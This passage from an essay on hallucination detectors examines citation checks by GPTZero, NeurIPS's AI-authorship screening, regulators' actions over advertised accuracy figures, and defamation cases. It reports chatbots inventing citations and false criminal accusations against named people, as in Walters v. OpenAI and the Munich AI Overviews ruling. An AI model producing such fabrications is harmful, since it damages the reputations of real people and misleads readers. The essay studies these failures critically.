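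But the report weakens the distinction by printing both results side by side. It marks more than 20 of the 51 papers as probably either AI-generated or a mix of AI and human writing. An author can disprove a claim about a reference in a minute, but has no similar way to disprove a claim that AI wrote some or all of the paper.

The company told Goldman that its tool is more than 99% accurate. Shmatko and colleagues report that it catches 99 of 100 flawed citations, but that its false positive rate is "higher" than its miss rate because it flags anything it can't find online. They don't give the false positive rate or say how many flags the human reviewers rejected. The rate matters a great deal because GPTZero checked so many citations, about 242,000 if the papers had 50 references each. A false positive rate of only 1% would produce about 2,400 false flags, compared with the hundreds of hallucinated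 citations that the company says it found. At that rate, most of the accusations would have been wrong without the human check.

The human check also had limits, because GPTZero's staff did it while the company was promoting the product. Tian told Goldman that ICLR, another leading conference, had hired GPTZero after a similar investigation of its submissions.

Some of the "confirmed" cases are also debatable. In *I spot-checked one of the flagged papers*, a commenter on the forum Hacker News who knew a co-author of one named paper described checking its flagged reference. The cited work was real, but the reference left out two authors, added another and gave the wrong conference. The commenter thought other papers on the list were much worse. GPTZero's definition of a hallucinated citation includes dropping authors, yet one of its examples of a merely "flawed" citation has an author missing.

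Another team wrote to GPTZero that it had made a mistake in generating a reference for its paper, and supplied the real one it had meant to cite. GPTZero added this explanation in a note below the table but left the original entry in place.

Outsiders can also guess wrongly about how an error arose. Ansari found one of the fake references in an earlier preprint and suggested that a language model had learned it there. But the titles of the preprint and the flagged paper name the same method, so the preprint looks like an earlier version of the same work. The authors may have kept an old mistake, and somebody would have to ask them to find out.

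### The KPMG report

In June 2026 GPTZero published a similar investigation of a much more powerful target, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting and consulting firms. *Chasing the Hallucinations* examines the 45 citations in KPMG's October 2025 report on companies' use of AI agents and gives a verdict and reason for each. GPTZero judged 16 to be hallucinations and five to be real. It was unsure about 12 and couldn't determine the source of another 12.

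Most news summaries used only the figure of five. The OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor, describes the report's citations and case studies as mostly "fabricated or misattributed". But GPTZero lists a possible real source for each of the 16 hallucinated citations, which typically had the wrong title and the wrong author or date. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) gives a more careful account, noting that nobody has confirmed how far KPMG used AI.

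GPTZero also checked whether the sources supported what KPMG had written. Six of the 16 hallucinated citations led to a source that supported the claim, while only one of the five real citations fully supported its claim and two didn't support theirs at all. A reader who wanted to know whether the report was true would have learned more from this check than from the check for hallucinated citations.

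It also found the more serious errors. KPMG's report cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway was using AI agents, but the release never mentions them. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients* says that the Financial Times verified the errors, and that UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed what the report said about them. ThreatCluster's *KPMG Withdraws AI Report Amid Hallucination Claims* says that KPMG took the report off its websites and began investigating how it came to be published.

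By then trade publications and a Czech newspaper had covered the report, and chatbots were citing it. This is the best argument for publishing names, because readers can't discount a false report unless they know which report it is. A firm that sells advice can also defend itself.

Many of the people a citation checker flags are less able than established researchers to bear the consequences of its errors. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references and estimated that papers from 2025 contain at least 146,932 hallucinated ones, which were especially common among small and early-career teams. The fake references also disproportionately credited men and scholars who were already prominent, so leaving references unchecked disadvantages women and less prominent scholars.

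### A detector of AI authorship

In 2026 the NeurIPS position paper track, for papers that argue a viewpoint, required authors to write the final text substantially themselves. The chairs ran 969 submissions through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a passage. Unlike a hallucination detector, Pangram doesn't test whether anything in the paper is true or supported. An accurate paper should therefore still fail if AI wrote it, and invented citations shouldn't cause a human-written paper to fail.

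NeurIPS (2026) explains the procedure in unusual detail. Pangram had an agreement not to retain the submissions. It divided each paper into passages and scored the paper by the share it classed as AI-generated. At the default setting, 28.2% of papers scored 100%. The chairs suspected that long passages might exaggerate AI use, so they switched to passages of about 100 words, accepting that this would miss some AI writing. They also tested a dozen ways of using AI on ten human-written passages, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses.

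The chairs then rejected 178 papers (18.4%), with no appeal under normal circumstances, and asked for evidence from authors that another 123 papers had followed the rules. Of the rejected papers, 77 had a score of at least 0.9, and the chairs needed no further evidence against them. Another 22 had a score of at least 0.5, and their authors had declared no AI use.

The other 79 raise a harder problem. They scored at least 0.8, which would normally have allowed an appeal. Appeals were denied because an author had submitted several papers alone, at least one of them above the threshold, or because one of the authors had another rejected paper. A researcher could therefore lose the right to appeal because of a co-author's other submissions.

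False accusations were probably few. The chairs cite audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, or about one false positive among 969 papers. In their own control test, none of 159 papers from 2022, before ChatGPT, had half or more of its passages flagged. That sample is too small to rule out a rate of nearly 2%, or about 18 papers, though the stricter settings they used for decisions should make the true number lower. They counted AI translation as a borderline use but published no results by authors' first language, so nobody can tell whether people who write in a second language were at greater risk.

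### What a flagged person is owed

These cases suggest four duties for anyone who uses a checker to judge other people's writing.

A person flagged by a checker should get the evidence. For a citation, this means the reference, the places searched and the closest match. GPTZero did this well in both investigations, which is why others could find its debatable cases. A score of 0.85 from an authorship detector is much weaker evidence, because the author can't look anything up to rebut it.

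A human should examine each flag before it has consequences. Testing the program isn't enough, since even an excellent program makes mistakes about individuals. The reviewer should be able to read the language and find the source. If someone could lose a publication because of the flag, at least one reviewer should have no financial interest in the result.

The person should hear about it before the public does. GPTZero's report doesn't mention contacting the authors first. Had it done so, the authors who had mixed up a reference could have supplied the right one before their paper appeared in the table. A notice might read:

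"We could not find the work cited as reference 14 in your paper. We searched Google Scholar, CrossRef and the journal's website on 3 March. The closest match is attached. If the work exists, please send us a link or a scan by 17 March. We will then publish our findings with your reply. We make no claim about how the error arose."

Readers have a competing interest in finding out quickly. Two weeks' notice would have made little difference to them in these cases. The KPMG report had been public for more than seven months when GPTZero published its findings, so waiting another two weeks would have added about 6% to the delay. But two weeks is far too long if a clinical guideline gives ten times the right dose.

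In urgent cases, it helps to separate correcting the text from accusing its author. If a paper gives a wrong dose, the journal can attach a warning within the hour because readers need to know that the number is wrong. It can consider later whether the author used AI or was careless, since those allegations require more proof than the error itself, and a hallucination detector doesn't supply it.

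Finally, the person should be able to appeal to somebody other than whoever raised the flag. If the appeal succeeds, the correction should appear in the same place as the accusation. The NeurIPS chairs argue that authors who rely heavily on AI should keep records, and that the research community shouldn't bear the burden of drawing finer distinctions. They have a point, given the number of submissions. But they asked for a version history showing the paper before and after AI edits, and they hadn't told authors to keep one in the policy they announced, so someone who wrote honestly in a single file might have nothing to show.

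Allowing appeals for all 178 rejected papers would have raised the number of possible cases from 123 to 301. The chairs could have kept the work manageable by accepting other evidence, such as a ten-minute call in which the author explains the argument. Appealing a flagged citation takes almost no effort, because the author only has to produce the source.

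## What sellers and deployers may promise, and what the law requires

Buyers of AI products often have to rely on a single figure, such as GPTZero's claim that its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. Ordinary consumer protection law already covers such claims, and in 2024 Texas used it against a company that advertised a very low hallucination rate.

### One severe hallucination in 100,000

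Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that gives doctors and nurses draft summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. When Pieces Technologies (2023) announced that it had produced a million summaries, it reported a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.1%. It credited a combination of methods, including "adversarial AI" and human supervision, and said it guaranteed the rate by contract through a programme called SafeRead.

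The promised error rate came from a check in which somebody looked for errors, decided which were severe, and divided the count by the number of summaries. A hospital that reads only the rate can't see those decisions. A contractual guarantee doesn't solve this problem, since a customer can normally claim only for errors that somebody has found.

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces later claimed a critical hallucination rate below 0.001% and a severe hallucination rate below 1 per 100,000. Both limits equal 1 in 100,000, a hundredth of the 2023 figure. The 2023 announcement gave its rate as "<.001", without a percent sign, and adding one would turn 1 in 1,000 into 1 in 100,000. The software may have improved a hundredfold, and the chief executive said at the time that it was on track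 for one error in a million summaries. But a mistake with the percent sign would have produced the same change, and a hospital couldn't have told from the advertisement which had happened.

A rate that low is also very expensive to prove. Suppose reviewers read $n$ summaries and find no severe hallucinations at all. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, they need

$$(1 - 0.00001)^n \le 0.05, \quad \text{so } n \approx 300{,}000$$

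Reading 300,000 summaries at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. Testing the original claim of 0.1% would have taken only about 3,000 summaries and 100 hours. A company could reach a tiny rate with much less work by counting only the errors that its own detector or its users reported, but that rate would leave out undetected errors.

In September 2024 Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces, which had been receiving patient data in real time from at least four major Texas hospitals. According to the announcement, the company's advertised figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived the hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The announcement doesn't include a corrected rate.

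Pieces denied any wrongdoing. According to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, the company said that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately, and that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented an agreement that never mentions safety. It also said that the industry has no common system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. The word "severe" has no common definition, so two companies could report very different rates for the same summaries. That is a good reason to print the definition beside the rate, which Pieces then agreed to do.

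Under the settlement described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its AI's output, it must either explain what the measure means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about the known limits of its products, the risks to patients from inaccurate output, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely.

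Pieces paid no penalty. Rangel (2024) notes in *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* that the duties run through 2029. Pieces said, however, that the attorney general could end them after a year. Breaking the agreement would be prima facie evidence of a violation of Texas consumer law, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. A court would then presume a violation unless Pieces could rebut it. Smarter Technologies, a healthcare automation company, bought Pieces in September 2025.

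The case ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the figures were false. It is weak evidence that the software was unsafe, but a much better guide to what a regulator expects to see alongside a hallucination rate.

### A detector sold as 98% accurate

The second case concerned a detector sold by Workado, which estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Workado advertised it as 98% accurate. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, alleged that the model had learned to classify only academic writing, while customers were submitting marketing copy. Independent testing on general text put its accuracy at 53%, and an FTC official compared the product to a coin toss.

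Even the meaning of the 53% is unclear. The FTC's press release applies it to general-purpose content as a whole, while the agency's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) applies it to AI-generated text that is not academic. A detector that caught 53% of AI-written texts and flagged no human-written ones would be far better than a coin toss, but one that also flagged 53% of human-written texts would be worthless.

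The commissioners voted 3–0 for a final order in August 2025. It allows Workado to claim that a detector works only if the claim is not misleading and the company already has "competent and reliable evidence" for it, sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness. Workado must keep that evidence. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of the evidence on the product's web page within one day of making a claim.

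The order binds only Workado, and it covers programs that detect AI-generated or AI-altered content, not groundedness checkers. Workado settled, so no judge ruled on the FTC's allegations. But the FTC brought the case under a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which also applies to sellers of hallucination detectors. Those sellers should expect the agency to ask for the same kind of evidence.

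Sellers could easily repeat the mistake that the FTC alleged, because detectors' results vary so much with the material. If GauntletScore's owners sold it to an engineering firm by citing its 91% catch rate on RAGTruth, the figure would be genuine, but the firm would probably get a rate closer to the 60% that GauntletScore caught on experts' questions. A test on answers from last year's chatbot may also be a poor guide to this year's, which makes different mistakes.

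Researchers who give a detector away have no customers to deceive, so their main duty is disclosure, both in the paper and beside the download link.

### "Guaranteeing", "eliminating" and "hallucination-free"

Sellers can also promise too much without using a number. In its developer documentation, Microsoft suggests using its groundedness checker on summaries of medical news articles, "guaranteeing that readers obtain accurate and reliable medical information". But if the article exaggerates what a drug can do, the checker should approve a summary that repeats the exaggeration.

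On the same page, Microsoft advises keeping sources accurate, which would be unnecessary if the checker could guarantee accuracy. When the company launched the feature that rewrites unsupported text, it said the feature did not guarantee perfect accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination correction tool*. Microsoft's engineers evidently understand this limit, but a developer who copies the sentence about medical news into a sales brochure will repeat the guarantee without the caveat. An accurate version of that sentence would be "can help find statements in the summary that the article does not support".

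Abridge, which sells an AI scribe, reports in *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* ("confabulation" is another word for hallucination) that its checker caught 97% of the unsupported claims in a benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic consultations, compared with 82% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Abridge correctly calculates that GPT-4o therefore missed six times as many (18% against 3%).

This is a strong result, but catching 97% of unsupported claims doesn't eliminate them. Abridge built the benchmark itself, partly by altering sound claims to make them unsupported, and real mistakes may be harder to spot. Abridge also reports only the share of unsupported claims each system caught. A checker that flagged every sentence would score 100% on that measure, so the 97% means little without the rate of false flags. GPT-4o is also an old model now.

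Abridge is more candid in the paper than in its title. It explains how it grades support and severity, gives an example of a reasonable inference that a strict checker might flag, and acknowledges that no guardrail is perfect. But it also states that its guardrails and the clinician's review together ensure factual accuracy. Experiments on how people review AI text provide little support for that claim.

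Khalil writes in the subtitle of his article on Tortus's checker that the checker removes 93% of "detected" hallucinations. A hurried reader will probably miss the word "detected", which is the only qualification, and remember that the checker removes 93% of hallucinations.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put more than 200 legal questions to research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters had promoted as avoiding hallucinations. Depending on the tool, between 17% and 33% of the answers contained a hallucination, which the researchers defined as getting the law wrong or citing a source that did not support the answer.

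LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Read narrowly, this means only that each link leads to a real document, which can be true even when the answer misdescribes the case. A hurried lawyer could easily take it as a promise that the answer is accurate. The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a legal database, which did so in 43% of its answers, so the sellers had a real improvement to advertise. These results are for 2024 products and don't show how often current legal tools make errors.

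### European rules on accuracy and defective products

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these promises. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants and AI in medical devices that need outside approval. The supplier must make the system suitably accurate and state its accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions. It must also design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without thinking. Overseers would find this harder if the system showed only a green tick with no explanation.

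For uses such as hiring, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed during 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, they moved the start from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. These duties still won't cover many uses of hallucination detectors. An ordinary chatbot that answers questions about the news, for example, is not a high-risk system. Whether an AI scribe is high-risk depends largely on whether the law treats it as a medical device and, if so, which class it falls into.

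New EU product liability rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software as a product. Someone injured by a defective product has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. It can also order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company does not comply.

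Under these rules, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the company presented it. A label such as "verified accurate" could therefore increase the company's liability by raising what users may reasonably expect. The company can't exclude this liability in its contract with the injured person.

The rules cover death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not damage to reputation or purely financial loss. Free, open-source software released outside a commercial activity is exempt, which protects most academic teams. A company that builds an exempt detector into its own product is still liable for defects in that product.

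Courts have yet to decide how far the rules cover wrong answers. The directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a newspaper column that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader suffered a skin reaction, but the court held, under the older directive, that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company whose chatbot recommended a tenfold overdose might argue that it, too, had only supplied wrong information. The patient could reply that the company sold a program meant to produce correct answers, and that it malfunctioned. The patient seems to have the better argument, particularly if the company also advertised a checker.

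### False statements about people

When an AI system falsely accuses someone, the usual claim is for defamation. The best-known American case is Walters v. OpenAI, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Riehl was suspicious and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

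*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2025), sets out three separate reasons why Walters lost. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position, who had seen OpenAI's warnings and knew that ChatGPT made things up, would not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

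Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make mistakes. The court answered that this standard would make a company liable for every error, however careful it had been. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, so Volokh's argument that skipping a feasible check may be negligent remains largely untested. Goldman adds that judging companies by industry standards is difficult because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets those standards itself.

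An approval label could weaken the defence that worked for OpenAI in *Walters v OpenAI*. The court relied on the chatbot's warnings and on Riehl's experience with it. If a green tick had appeared beside the accusation, OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that no reasonable reader would believe it. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that even without such a label, warnings may count for less as people come to trust AI more. Tedone adds that a claimant like Walters would probably struggle under English law, because a false statement that reaches one sceptical reader is unlikely to cause the "serious harm" the law requires.

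A court in Munich took a much stricter view on 28 May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had falsely linked two publishing companies to scams. The court held Google directly liable and issued an interim injunction, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The judges rejected Google's argument that users should check the results for themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google intends to appeal.

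The Munich court refused Google the protection that search engines have for other people's content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives the court's reasons: AI Overviews use their own words, they contain claims found in no source, and victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Each further violation could bring a fine of up to €250,000.

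The second reason describes the type of error that groundedness checkers look for. A checker might have stopped these accusations, but only if it could distinguish the publishers from the companies the system had confused them with. The pages the system read may well have described real scams by those other companies, so a checker that missed the mix-up could have found apparent support for every accusation.

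### Does checking give a company knowledge of falsehood?

American public figures can win a defamation case only if they prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. This could give companies a reason not to check what their chatbots write. Suppose a chatbot writes that a radio host stole money. If the company's checker gave that sentence a support score of 0.05 and the company showed it anyway, the host's lawyer could use the score as evidence in court. A company without a checker would have no such record and would know nothing in particular about the sentence.

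Early internet companies similarly risked liability for moderating what their users posted. In 1991 a federal court in New York found that CompuServe, which did not review its forums, was not liable for a libel posted there. Four years later a New York state court treated its rival Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress then passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act so that companies would not be punished for moderating. But Section 230 protects them against claims over what other people write, and it may well not cover text that a company's own AI produces.

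Walters v. OpenAI, by contrast, gives a company's lawyers an argument in favour of checking. The judge treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucinations as evidence against actual malice, and Goldman reads the ruling as implying that such efforts rule it out altogether. Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), notes that the company's warnings also counted against a finding of negligence. The ruling can't settle the question, because it comes from one trial court and the claimant never challenged OpenAI's expert.

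A flag also doesn't establish that a publisher knew a claim was false. If a checker with GauntletScore's average error rates reviews 1,000 claims, 100 of them unsupported, it flags 77 of the unsupported claims and about 162 of the 900 supported ones, so only 32% of its flags are correct. Some of the unsupported claims will also be true. The US Supreme Court has held that recklessness requires a publisher to have had serious doubts about the truth of a statement, and a one-in-three chance that a source doesn't support the statement is weak evidence of such doubts. A very low score on a criminal accusation against a named person is stronger evidence.

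Courts have hardly begun to consider whether a program's output can show what a company knew. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false accusations by its Bard chatbot. He alleges that Google deliberately biased the program against him, and his evidence includes the chatbot's own statements. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case and declined to reject that theory before the parties had exchanged evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The judge did not find the theory true. But if a claim that relies on a chatbot's account of its own programming can survive a motion to dismiss, a company should assume that a court will also consider its checker's logs.

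Refusing to check for errors also carries legal risk. The Supreme Court has held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but deliberately avoiding the truth can. An internal email advising against a checker because of what it might find would greatly help a plaintiff. Companies also learn of errors from the people harmed by them. Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Google left the false statements about the Munich publishers uncorrected after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

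Ignorance protects a company even less in other areas of law. The EU's product liability rules don't depend on what the company knew, so a checker that prevents injuries reduces the company's risk of liability. An advertiser needs evidence before making a claim, and can't defend a figure by saying that it never tested the product.

The danger is therefore real but fairly narrow, and falls mainly on companies that record flags and do nothing about them, as can happen when they run a checker only for monitoring. If a checker wrongly approves an accusation, the log helps the company because it records a reasonable attempt to catch the error. A deployer can avoid most of the risk by holding back any flagged accusation against a named person until somebody has confirmed it, but this will suppress some true statements, which harms the public. Deleting the log after each check, which data protection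 law may favour, removes both evidence that could harm the company and evidence that it acted responsibly.

### Rewriting a label

Suppose a hospital's chatbot shows this label beside an answer about a patient's tablets:

"✓ Verified accurate. Severe hallucination rate: 0.1%."

The figure could come from an honest test. Suppose reviewers read 500 answers, each with six statements, that the checker had approved in full. They found at least one unsupported statement in 60 of the answers, and judged that three statements in all could have affected someone's treatment. Those three are 0.1% of the 3,000 statements. But a patient reads a whole answer, and 12% of the answers contained an unsupported statement.

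The words are more misleading than the number. The program didn't verify that anything was accurate, because it only compared the answer with the patient's records. "Severe" excludes nearly all the errors that the reviewers found, and the patient has no way of knowing where they drew the line. An accurate label would be:

"Our program compared this answer with your medication list and your last clinic letter, and found support for all six statements. It did not check whether those records are correct or whether the answer leaves anything out. In October 2026 our staff reviewed 500 answers that had passed this check. Sixty contained at least one statement that the records did not support, and three of those statements could have affected treatment. Please speak to your pharmacist before changing a dose."

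On a phone, the hospital could show the first two sentences and the advice about the pharmacist, and link to the test results. If it hasn't run such a test, it should leave out the figures and say that it doesn't know how often the check is wrong, even if the seller's brochure gives a number.
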